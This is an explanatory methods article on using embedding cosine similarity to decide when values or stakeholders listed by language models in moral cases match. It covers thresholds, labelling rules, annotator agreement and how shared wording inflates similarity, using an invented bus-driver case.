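# Matching Moral Values and Stakeholders by Embedding Similarity: Procedure, Calibration and Errors

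## The task and the method: from two lists to a similarity score

Embedding similarity is a numerical measure of how alike two texts are. A trained model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a formula compares the two lists. The measure is commonly used to search and sort large collections of documents. Researchers who study the moral reasoning of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) use it to compare answers about which values and people matter in a moral case. The answers are short phrases in the model's own wording, so the researchers have to decide which phrases in one answer match those in another.

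### One case and two answers

Suppose a doctor finds that a patient has epilepsy. The patient drives a city bus, has kept the diagnosis from the bus company, and asks the doctor to keep quiet too. A researcher asks a model to list the values at stake and the people affected by the doctor's decision (the stakeholders), then asks the same model the same question again. The two answers used here, and the similarity scores given for them below, are invented.

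| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Values | patient privacy; safety of the passengers; duty to tell the truth; respect for the driver's livelihood | medical confidentiality; protecting people on the bus; honesty; respect for the driver's autonomy; trust in doctors |
| Stakeholders | the driver; the passengers; the bus company; the driver's family | the patient; people riding the bus; the employer; the doctor |

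Most readers would find privacy, the passengers' safety and honesty in both runs. Livelihood appears only in the first run, and autonomy and trust appear only in the second. A bioethicist might object that privacy and confidentiality are different, which is one reason a real study needs written rules for when two values count as the same. Three stakeholders also appear in both runs, though only someone who has read the case can tell that "the driver" and "the patient" are the same person.

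Agreement between the two lists is usually measured with precision and recall. If the first run is the reference list, precision is the share of the second run's values that have a counterpart in the first (3 out of 5, or 0.60), and recall is the share of the first run's values that have a counterpart in the second (3 out of 4, or 0.75). The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark that compares model-written comments on proposed US regulations with human ones, uses the same two measures, the share of the model's claims that people also made and the share of people's claims that the model also made. With two runs of one model, the choice of reference list is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect F1 because swapping the lists only swaps precision and recall.

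All of these figures depend on the count of three, which a person got by reading. A study with thousands of lists needs an automatic way to get this count.

### Why comparing the words fails

Comparing four values with five gives 20 possible pairs. No pair has identical wording, so exact matching finds no agreement. The Jaccard index is a looser comparison that divides the number of distinct words two phrases share by the total number of distinct words in both. Its highest score among the 20 pairs, 4/6 or 0.67, goes to "respect for the driver's livelihood" and "respect for the driver's autonomy", which are different values. "Duty to tell the truth" and "honesty" score zero, although they express much the same value.

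Real lists vary in wording on a much larger scale. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, took 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit and had the model GPT-4o name the value behind each of the two options in one to four words. This produced 2,288 distinct labels, about one for every five options. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, extracted 3,307 distinct values from 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Three quarters of those values each appeared in less than 0.04% of the conversations, or at most about 120. The labels include "personal autonomy", "team autonomy", "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy". An exact comparison treats these four as no more alike than any other four labels. Huang and colleagues regard them as versions of one value that differ by setting, though a researcher studying medical ethics might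 well want to keep "patient autonomy" separate. Both teams used embeddings to group their labels.

### Which findings depend on matching

Agreement between runs is the simplest case. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, Jain, Suh and colleagues (2025) had three models each read one interview with an art therapist six times and list its themes. They grouped two themes together when the similarity between them was above 0.70, and kept a theme if it appeared in at least half of the six runs. Whether a theme looked stable therefore depended on which wordings were grouped together. The same grouping let them compare models. A theme about integrating Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, appeared in 50% of one model's runs, 83% of another's and 66% of the third's.

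Comparisons between prompts raise the same problem. A prompt in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tells the model to aim for at least five distinct stakeholders and describe them concretely, while one in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) asks only for the key stakeholders. On the bus case, the first prompt would probably give a longer list with more specific names. To find out whether the prompt changed which stakeholders the model considers or only what it calls them, a researcher has to match the two lists first.

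Other work compares models with people. Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 56 studies that used language models to find themes in texts. About a quarter of those studies automatically scored the models' themes against human ones. The published work closest to the bus example is *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* by Zhu and Lazar (2026). They used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written rubrics, or checklists of points that a good analysis should cover, and had 11 models write rubrics for the same dilemmas. Across 100 cases, they counted 5,748 points found only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 found only in the human ones. These totals depend heavily on the matching, because each missed pair can add a point to both.

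### From a phrase to a score

An embedding model turns a text of any ordinary length into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is always the same. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025), in *EmbeddingGemma*, describe how Google's small open model of that name does this. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token based on that token and the others. It then averages those vectors and passes the average through two further layers to produce 768 numbers. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models with vectors of between 384 and 4,096 numbers. The information is spread over many positions in the list, so no single number is likely to stand for "privacy".

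Cosine similarity compares two such vectors, u and v, by the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, if u = (2, 1, 2) and v = (1, 2, 2), the dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8 and each vector has length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. Doubling every entry of v would not change the cosine, because the top and bottom would both double. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) scales all vectors to length 1 beforehand,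 which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

Embedding similarity is appealing largely because it is fast. The language model BERT had to process two sentences together to compare them, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million comparisons and about 65 hours of computing. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) adapted BERT to embed each sentence once and then compared the vectors, which reduced the time to about five seconds.

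### What training teaches the model

The cosine of two vectors means something only because of how the model got its numbers. Training starts from pairs of related texts and adjusts the model so that related texts end up close together and unrelated ones far apart. The name for this is contrastive training. In its simplest form, set out in *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025), each example has a text s, a related text s⁺ and an unrelated text s⁻, and the model receives a penalty, or loss:

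$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(s,\,s^+)}}{e^{\cos(s,\,s^+)} + e^{\cos(s,\,s^-)}}$$

If the related text scores 0.8 and the unrelated one 0.2, the loss is about 0.44. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 1.04. Training adjusts the model's internal settings a little at a time, over many examples, to lower the loss.

The unrelated texts usually come from the related pairs themselves. Training handles examples in batches, and for each text, the partners of all the other texts in the batch serve as the unrelated ones. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian models, uses batches of 48 pairs, so each text is compared with its own partner and 47 others. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) notes that in large batches or narrow subject areas, some of the supposedly unrelated texts are in fact related, and training pushes them apart anyway. For example, a batch drawn from medical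 ethics could easily hold both "patient privacy" and "medical confidentiality" as members of different pairs. EmbeddingGemma's training leaves out exact duplicates, but this would not help with two different wordings of one idea.

The choice of related pairs matters even more for moral lists. EmbeddingGemma first trained on data that included billions of pairs of web page titles and body text. A later stage used a smaller, cleaner set, with some wrong answers chosen to be hard to tell from the right ones. A title is related to its article but doesn't mean the same thing, so a model trained on such pairs learns something closer to relatedness than to equivalence. It may therefore give livelihood and autonomy a high similarity score in a case about a bus driver's job, even though they are different values.

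### A degree of similarity is not a decision

Cosine similarity is a matter of degree, but counting matches requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two phrases name the same value. The formula doesn't supply a cutoff, so researchers usually choose a threshold and count two items as the same if their score is at or above it. Jain and colleagues and Zhu and Lazar both set the threshold at 0.70. Zhu and Lazar warn that two points above the threshold can still differ in detail and two below it can express the same concern, so they also had a language model read the full rubrics and kept only the one-sided points on which both methods agreed.

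*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) supports this warning with measurements. It compared many models' answers to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor involving time. Answers to different prompts had a median cosine of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. When a language model did the sorting, 54% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.7 and 20% scored above 0.8. A pair that shared an idea had a higher cosine than a pair that did not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These were whole answers, so the exact figures may not hold for three-word phrases. But two lists of values for one moral case are also answers to the same prompt, so the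 method must distinguish different ideas about the same subject, which is harder than distinguishing unrelated texts.

Closeness between vectors may tell us little about whether texts are similar. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, point out that people routinely assume close vectors mean similar texts, when they only have grounds to believe that similar texts get close vectors. In their tests, the closeness of two representations of a sentence did not predict whether they would do equally well on language tasks. However, they used general language models without the contrastive training described above, so their result is only weak evidence against models built for comparison.

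Reporting the average cosine avoids the yes-or-no decision. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* does this for human and model labels of the same utterances, where each label already has a partner. Items in two free lists have no such pairing, and an average hides which of them match, which is what a moral comparison is meant to find. A mean of 0.70 could come from ten pairs near 0.70, or from five perfect matches and five pairs at 0.40.

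### False matches and missed matches

A threshold can produce two kinds of error. A false match is a pair that the method counts as the same but people judge different. A missed match is a pair that people judge the same but the method counts as different. Here are invented scores for four of the 20 value pairs, with a threshold of 0.70. The other 16 all score below 0.60, and people judge them all different.

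| Pair | Cosine (invented) | People | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| patient privacy / medical confidentiality | 0.76 | same | same |
| safety of the passengers / protecting people on the bus | 0.72 | same | same |
| duty to tell the truth / honesty | 0.61 | same | different: missed match |
| respect for the driver's livelihood / respect for the driver's autonomy | 0.83 | different | same: false match |

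Each error moves the reported agreement in its own direction:

| Errors present | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| missed match only | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| false match only | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| both | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The missed match makes the model look less consistent than it was. The false match makes it look more consistent, and hides the fact that the driver's livelihood is missing from the second answer. In the last row, both errors are present and the agreement score is exactly right, but the list of shared values omits honesty and includes a value that the two runs did not share. Reporting only F1 would not reveal these errors.

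Changing the threshold does not fix the example. Lowering it to 0.60 adds the honesty pair but keeps the false match, and raising it to 0.85 removes the false match along with every true one. *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025) reports a similar problem in merging different names for the same technology. Comparing spellings missed pairs such as "llm" and "large language model", but four embedding models did not separate synonyms from distinct terms cleanly enough to help. The project kept comparing spellings, partly for this reason and partly because of the computing that embeddings required.

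Precision and recall measure both how accurately the method matches pairs and, as in the table of errors, how far two lists agree. The method labelled three pairs as the same and two of them were, so its precision on pairs is 0.67. It found two of the three true pairs, so its recall is also 0.67. When the scores for pairs are poor, the scores for lists are hard to trust.

### The procedure in order

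1. Collect the lists, and record the case, prompt, model and run behind each one.
2. Write rules for when two items name the same value or the same stakeholder.
3. Clean the text, so that wording that comes from the prompt or the format does not drive the scores.
4. Embed every item with one model and compute the cosine for every pair across the two lists.
5. Have people judge a sample of pairs under the written rules, choose the threshold from their judgments, and estimate how many false and missed matches it lets through.
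6. Apply the threshold and score the whole lists, with precision, recall and F1 or with a version that gives partial credit.
7. Look for the errors that embeddings are prone to, such as opposites and values that are related but distinct, and send doubtful pairs to a person or to a second language model that reads both items.
8. Repeat the analysis with a different embedding model, choosing its threshold afresh, and check whether the conclusion is still the same.

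## Writing rules for when two values are the same

The threshold will come from human judgments, so the judges need to agree on what "same" means. In *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity* (Hossain, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), two annotators rated how similar pairs of documents were, either overall or in one stated respect. Their agreement was 0.50 for overall similarity and 0.91 when a respect was stated, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both annotators were authors of the paper and the texts were whole documents, so rules may help less with three-word values.

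Existing rules vary with their purpose. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, in *What Values should an Agent Align with?* (2022), describe Axies, a method in which small groups read public comments and draw up lists of values. A group merges two values if it finds them "conceptually identical", and has to work out what that means. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, are much stricter. Each of their values is a card listing what a person pays attention to when choosing. They merge two cards only if all of these hold:

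- people following either card would attend to exactly the same things;
- the author of one card would feel that the other captures it fully;
- the cards are about equally detailed;
- the authors would regard any remaining difference as an oversight.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures how varied a model's answers are. It counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. That rule would treat "patient privacy" and "medical confidentiality" as the same, since a doctor who has read the first gains little from the second. The card rule would probably treat them as different, because privacy also covers things like undressing behind a curtain.

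### Five tests

A labelling guide can break the question into five tests:

- **Replacement:** could one item take the other's place without changing the moral analysis?
- **Direction:** do both items favour the same action?
- **Bearer:** do they concern the same person's interest, for example the same person's privacy?
- **Kind:** are both values, both rights or both duties?
- **Breadth:** are they equally general?

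The test of kind follows *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which defines values as goods or ideals that people pursue, rights as claims that individuals have against others, and duties as obligations that people owe. The paper's dataset contains values, rights and duties that GPT-4 listed for 31,000 everyday situations. The law and property pairs below come from that dataset, and the other three are invented for the bus case. A philosopher could dispute several of the answers.

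| Pair | Replacement | Direction | Bearer | Kind | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient privacy / medical confidentiality | yes | yes, silence | yes | unclear | no, privacy is broader |
| respect for the law / duty to obey the law (speeding to get one's wife to a hospital) | yes | yes, against speeding | no particular person | no | yes |
| right to property / duty to respect others' property (robbing someone for food) | yes | yes, against robbing | depends on the definition | no | yes |
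| driver's livelihood / driver's autonomy | no | yes, silence | yes | yes | roughly |
| driver's well-being (keeping the job) / driver's well-being (not having a seizure at the wheel) | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Livelihood and autonomy pass every test except replacement, but they are two different values. Passing the other four tests therefore doesn't make two items the same, although failing one can be a reason to separate them. Annotators have to decide using the replacement test. It is also the vaguest test, because they can disagree about what would change the analysis, so the narrower tests help by giving them something definite to check.

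The test of kind would count "respect for the law" and "duty to obey the law" as different values. In a study of consistency between runs, such distinctions would mostly reflect chance differences in wording. The test makes more sense in a study of whether a model reasons in terms of rights or ideals, because there the wording is part of the finding.

"Bearer" needs a definition of its own. In the robbery case, the right belongs to the person robbed and the duty falls on the robber, but the property is the same person's. Defining the bearer as the person whose interest is at stake keeps the pair together. (Whether two descriptions pick out the same person is a separate problem, covered under stakeholders.)

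The two mentions of the driver's well-being have identical wording, so their cosine is exactly 1, yet one is a reason for silence and the other a reason to tell the bus company. Researchers could say that both runs valued the driver's well-being but disagreed about what serves it, or that they gave opposing reasons. Sorensen and colleagues avoid this choice by labelling separately whether each value, right or duty supports the action, opposes it or could do either. Adding this label seems to have little effect on reliability. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators marked which values appeared in 240 texts, and their agreement was 0.81 both for presence alone and for presence combined with stance. Criteria worded in opposite directions can also mean the same thing, so Zhu and Lazar let a criterion that rewards something match one that penalises its absence.

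Breadth is probably the hardest test to apply. For driving at the maximum speed of the road, Sorensen and colleagues' system produced "rule-following", "law-abiding behavior" and "duty to follow traffic laws", despite a step that removes repetitive items. These generally differ in scope, but here the only rules in question are traffic laws. Judging breadth within the case would therefore merge the three, and would also merge privacy and confidentiality in the bus case, where the only private matter is the diagnosis.

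### Two labels or three

A two-way label marks every pair as either same or different, as a threshold requires. It suits studies that count how many values recur between runs or how many points on an expert's checklist a model covers.

A three-way label adds "near" for pairs such as "safety of the passengers" and "public safety", where one item covers part of the other. It suits studies that test whether a prompt makes answers more specific or that sort values into families. *Classification and Clustering of Arguments with Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) used a similar middle label, "some similarity", for pairs in which one argument was much less specific than the other.

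Three-way labels ("same", "near" and "different") can be reduced to two later by counting "near" as either "same" or "different", and calculating the results both ways is a useful check. Suppose two lists of five values share two "same" pairs and two "near" pairs. F1 is 0.40 if "near" counts as "different" and 0.80 if it counts as "same", so any claim about consistency would depend on how the near pairs are counted. However, annotators can use "near" to avoid hard decisions.

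Finer scales can make agreement look better than it is. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), two annotators rated similarity of meaning on a five-point scale and came within one point of each other in 81.5% of comparisons. But two people picking ratings at random would come that close 52% of the time.

For a study of whether two runs raise the same considerations, the guide might read:

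1. Read the case, and the sentence in which each item appears.
2. Choose "same" if swapping the items would leave the reasons in both answers unchanged in this case.
3. Choose "near" if one item covers only part of what the other covers in this case.
4. Choose "different" if the items name different concerns or concern different people's interests.
5. Ignore whether an item is worded as a value, a right or a duty.
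6. Record separately which action each item favours.

Under these rules, the two mentions of the driver's well-being count as different, because keeping a job and avoiding a seizure at the wheel are different concerns. Researchers who only want to count which values a model names would drop the second half of rule 1 and treat the two mentions as the same.

### What annotators see, and how many are needed

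A short phrase can leave its author's meaning unclear. "Duty to tell the truth" in the bus case could be the doctor's duty or the driver's. In *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining* (van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers judged whether pairs of arguments about COVID-19 policy were similar. Their reliability was only 0.34, which the researchers attribute partly to limited context. Axies handles this better because the person who wrote a value explains it to the group and can call up the comments it was based on.

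Annotators should see the case and the sentence around each item. They should not see the cosine, the model's name or the prompt, any of which could sway them. This gives them more information than an embedding model that receives only the phrase. The model will miss some matches because it lacks the surrounding text, and no threshold will fix those.

At least two people should label every pair independently, with a third to settle disagreements. A pilot should use more people. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), five annotators judged whether simplified legal sentences kept their meaning. Three scored alike, and the other two scored like each other but differently from the three. Using only two annotators from the same group would have made the labels look reliable and hidden the other group's standard.

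*GENIE* (2026), which measures the novelty of texts, has a workable labeling procedure. It ran a pilot of 100 judgments, kept only annotators who followed the guidelines, and had two people label each pair. Each annotator made 1,500 judgments in about five hours, or one every 12 seconds, which is probably too fast for moral cases that need reading. Experienced annotators may also agree more often. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which had five people identify moralizing language, agreement was highest among the experts. Including some identical items and repeating some pairs in reverse order, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* does, can help catch inattention and inconsistency.

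Labellers should work independently before they discuss their labels. For *Charting the Moral Universe* (2026), three researchers grouped values from interviews about data visualization by talking until they all agreed. This can produce a sensible list, but it doesn't show whether other people would group the values the same way.

### Agreement beyond chance

Most pairs across two lists are different, so two annotators who nearly always answer "different" will agree often without sharing any idea of sameness. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, give the formula:

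$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. In this invented example, Ana and Ben label 100 pairs:

| | Ben: same | Ben: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: same | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Ana: different | 6 | 78 | 84 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

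They agree on 90 of the 100 pairs, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.16 × 0.18 + 0.84 × 0.82 = 0.718, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or about 0.65.

Kappa falls sharply when matches are rare. If Ana and Ben had agreed on 2 "same" pairs and 88 "different" ones, with the same 10 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.23. In an extreme case from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two people checked whether edits to 100 moral dilemmas had changed the intended feature. One answered yes 100 times and the other 98 times, so they agreed on 98% of the items, but kappa was 0.00. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), four text-labelling tasks with under 14% positive labels had raw agreement above 85% but a Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure to kappa, below 0.45.

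A guide can therefore be good despite a low kappa on rare matches, or bad despite high raw agreement. Publishing the whole two-by-two table lets readers see which is the case. It also lets them calculate the F1 of one annotator against the other, which ignores the easy pairs that both mark "different". The F1 is 2 × 12 / (16 + 18) = 0.71 in the first example and 2 × 2 / (6 + 8) = 0.29 in the second.

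Agreement on three-way labels should be measured with weighted kappa, which penalises some disagreements less than others. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses it for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, so that 0 against 0.5 counts as a smaller disagreement than 0 against 1. "Near" would correspond to the middle score.

### The Axies experiments

Liscio and colleagues tested whether separate groups would arrive at the same values. Two groups, each with three researchers, worked through two collections of Dutch public comments, 59,461 on lifting COVID-19 measures and 3,221 on local energy policy. Each researcher first spent a little over an hour listing values alone. The group then spent about two hours merging its three lists, using software that showed the most similar pairs of values first. The groups ended up with 11 and 9 values for COVID-19,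 and 14 and 13 for energy.

Crowd workers then labelled 100 comments on each topic with the values from each list. Three workers labelled each comment, and a value counted if at least two of them chose it. The researchers compared a value on one list with a value on the other using the Jaccard index, counting shared comments instead of shared words. Nobody judged directly whether the two values were the same.

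Every value overlapped with at least one on the other group's list. Some pairs are obvious, such as "economic prosperity" and "economic security". Less obviously, "planning for rainy days" went with "technical reliability", and one group's "fairness" was split between the other's "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits". Liscio and colleagues conclude that the lists were consistent but not identical.

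The evidence for this is fairly weak. A single shared comment is enough to create some overlap, and two different values can easily appear in the same comment. The researchers judged consistency by inspection, without a statistical test, and say better experiments should check it.

Their ratings of how easily people could tell values apart are more useful for a labelling guide, because they give a good reason to have a "near" label. Workers rated pairs of values from the same list from 1 to 5. The average rating was below 3 for 14.3% of the COVID-19 pairs and 22.5% of the energy pairs, although the groups had just spent two hours merging duplicates.

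### Newer evidence on human agreement

There appear to be no newer studies that measure how often people agree that two free-text values are equivalent. The closest results come from easier or different tasks. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people read 1,000 short texts and chose the main value in each from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten. They agreed only 62.4% of the time (kappa 0.58), even with definitions and examples. Agreement was higher, at 0.81, in *Pseudo-Deliberation*, where annotators also worked with a fixed set of values.

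Agreement is lower when people compare free texts. In *PAKT* (2024), annotators judged which of two arguments was more similar to a third, with a kappa of 0.25. Agreement among van der Meer and colleagues' crowd workers was 0.34. These coefficients aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and base rates differ, but comparing two free-text values seems more like these tasks than like picking from a list. Agreement near 0.4 in a pilot would not be surprising.

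More encouragingly, Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of their participants felt the merged version of their value represented them well. However, accepting a merged card is easier than independently deciding that two cards are the same.

### How human agreement limits the matcher

Ana and Ben disagree on 10 of their 100 pairs. On each of those, an automatic matcher will agree with only one of them, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 95%. Ana's F1 against Ben is 0.71, so a matcher that scores 0.71 against Ben does about as well as a second person would.

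The trained classifier in NoveltyBench matched human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs, with an uncertainty of about 8 points either way because the sample is small. Whether 79% is good depends on how often two people would have agreed on the same pairs.

Having a third person settle the disagreements gives each pair a single answer, but that answer is still uncertain. Ana and Ben's sample could contain anywhere from 12 to 22 true matches, depending on how the third person labels the disputed pairs. If the disagreements come from two consistent standards, as in JUDGEBERT, a majority vote mostly reflects which standard more annotators used, and the guide should be rewritten to choose between them. Otherwise it helps to report the matcher's errors separately for the 90 agreed pairs and the 10 disputed ones, because an error on an agreed pair is much more likely to be a real matching error.

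## Preparing the text: how shared wording inflates similarity

Under the labelling guide, annotators ignore whether an item is worded as a value, a right or a duty, but an embedding model encodes the whole text, so "duty to" and "right to" affect the score. Items written in the same format therefore score as similar even when they name different things, and researchers have to decide how much of the format to remove before they compute cosine similarities.

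### The arithmetic of a shared part

Suppose every item opens with the same words. Treat each embedding as the sum of a shared part s, which comes from those words, and an own part, which comes from the rest. Two items are then u = s + a and v = s + b. Scale both to length 1 and assume that s is at right angles to a and b, so that its dot product with each of them is zero. If p is the squared length of s, each own part has a squared length of 1 − p, and

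$$\cos(u, v) = s \cdot s + a \cdot b = p + (1 - p)\cos(a, b)$$

If the shared part accounts for half of each embedding's squared length (p = 0.5), two items whose remaining parts are unrelated score 0.50. If the remaining parts have a cosine of 0.40, the items score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70, which passes the threshold Zhu and Lazar used.

| Shared part (p) | Score if own parts are unrelated | Score if own parts have cosine 0.40 | Own-part cosine needed to reach 0.70 |
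|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A shared part of the same size in every item raises all the scores and brings them closer together, but the same pairs still score highest. A threshold chosen from items in the same format would account for this. Problems arise when researchers use a threshold from texts in another format, or compare groups of items whose shared parts differ in size.

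Real embeddings do not divide this neatly into parts. Each token's vector depends on its neighbours, so "duty to" contributes differently before "tell the truth" than before "follow traffic laws". The shared words also make up a larger share of a three-word item than of a long one, and the parts are not necessarily at right angles to each other.

Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, found that the embeddings of different sentences share a large component in most of the 38 models they tested. They averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences in each model, and the length of the average ranged from 0.19 to 0.86. For vectors of length 1, the square of that length is the average cosine similarity of random pairs. Unrelated sentences therefore score about 0.04 on average in one model and 0.74 in another, even without a shared template.

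They also measured how much a shared opening raises similarity. In one model trained to follow instructions, putting "Classify the following text" in front of every sentence raised the length of the average embedding from 0.849 to 0.926. Squaring these lengths gives an average cosine between unrelated sentences of 0.72 without the instruction and 0.86 with it, so the instruction closed almost half of the gap to 1. A longer instruction about web searches raised the average cosine only to 0.74, which suggests that the number of shared words is a poor guide to their effect. "Duty to" is not an instruction, and its effect could be smaller.

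### Where the shared wording comes from

Prefixes are the easiest source of shared wording to see. More than half of the 218,000 items in the dataset of Sorensen and colleagues are rights or duties, typically worded like "Right to safety" and "Duty to follow traffic laws". Suppose one prompt asks for duties and another asks for values. Ideas from two runs of the first prompt share the prefix "duty to", but ideas from runs of different prompts do not. If p is 0.5 within the first prompt and 0.2 between the two (invented figures), a pair of ideas with an own-part cosine of 0.40 scores 0.70 within the first prompt and 0.52 between prompts. At a threshold of 0.70, the researcher would wrongly conclude that changing the prompt changed the model's values, because the scores differ only through the wording.

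Repeated rubric verbs also inflate similarity. For a case about a music journalist, Zhu and Lazar show four criteria that only the philosophers wrote and four that only GPT-5.4 wrote. Three of the philosophers' criteria begin "The response acknowledges" and three of the model's begin "Recognises". These habits raise the similarity scores among each writer's own criteria and lower the scores between writers, so two runs of one model would score as more similar than a model and a person who had the same concerns.

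Names and facts from the case can take up most of an item. "Respect for the driver's livelihood" and "respect for the driver's autonomy" share four of their five words. Every run on the bus case is about the same driver, but a prompt that asks for concrete descriptions will put the driver into more items than one that asks for general values, so the runs from the concrete prompt will look more consistent with each other.

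A shared subject raises similarity even without a shared opinion. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) followed comments in two political Reddit forums around 30 major US events. Comments from different threads became much more alike in the week of an event and the week after. The rise disappeared when they removed the main direction of variation in each week's embeddings, which they took to represent the news topic.

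A model's stock phrases are harder to separate from its ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had each model answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times and compared the answers by cosine similarity. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, answers to the same prompt share a language, a topic, a rough length and a chatbot's tone even when their ideas differ. In moral lists, phrases such as "respect for" and "balancing the interests of" probably raise similarity in the same way. A prompt that changed only the model's tone would therefore lower measured agreement with answers to the original prompt, even if the values stayed the same.

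Length also affects similarity. Liu and Shu isolated this effect by cutting the same 20,000 comments to different lengths. The table gives the average cosine between comments.

| Model | Cut to 10 words | Cut to 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, not trained to compare texts | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE, trained to compare texts | 0.452 | 0.612 |

Scores from a third model, mpnet, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear trend. On answers from the Stack Exchange websites, its scores fell with length up to about 40 words, so researchers can't assume the direction of the effect. With a model like BGE, a prompt that produces long items could look more consistent than one that produces short items. But most value statements are shorter than ten words, and the experiment doesn't show how a two-word label compares with a six-word one.

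### Label alone or label with its explanation

Models often generate an explanation with each value, and researchers can embed the label alone or with the explanation. The explanation helps with ambiguous labels such as "duty to tell the truth", because it gives the matcher some of the context that annotators see.

However, explanations bring in the facts of the case and often mention the opposing value. For telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, Sorensen and colleagues' explanation of honesty includes the point that the truth may hurt feelings. An explanation of the friend's well-being would also mention feelings, so the two opposing values would look more alike with their explanations than without them.

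Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026), in *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts*, tested this effect on three encyclopedia entries about ethical theories. They cut between 47% and 71% of the words by removing passages about rival theories, proper names, headings, citations and the intermediate steps of arguments. Similarity fell in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models, by an average of 0.02 to 0.04 depending on the pair of theories. The drop is small for so much cutting, and the experiment can't show which deletions caused it. The scores were also averages over whole entries of about 13,000 words, where a few sentences about a rival theory have little effect. In a 15-word explanation, a mention of the opposing value would probably have more effect.

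Using labels alone avoids these problems, but some models handle very short texts badly. *One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) compared cosines for single words with human similarity ratings. For the commercial model voyage-3, the correlation was about zero on bare words and 0.59 when a short instruction came before each word. For most value lists, a reasonable compromise is the label plus a few words identifying whose interest is at stake, such as "truthfulness (the doctor's)", without mentioning competing values.

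### Stripping repeated words

Deleting "duty to" and "right to" is easy and exactly repeatable. It suits the labelling guide, but not a study of whether a model reasons in terms of rights. It also makes the grammar inconsistent, because "duty to follow traffic laws" becomes the verb phrase "follow traffic laws" while a value such as "safety" remains a noun.

A more general rule is to delete any word that occurs in at least half of the items. Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, tried this on a 38-item questionnaire about industrial parks. They measured how much more similar items on the same topic were than items on different topics, relative to the overall spread of the scores. Deleting the common words preserved 85% of that gap.

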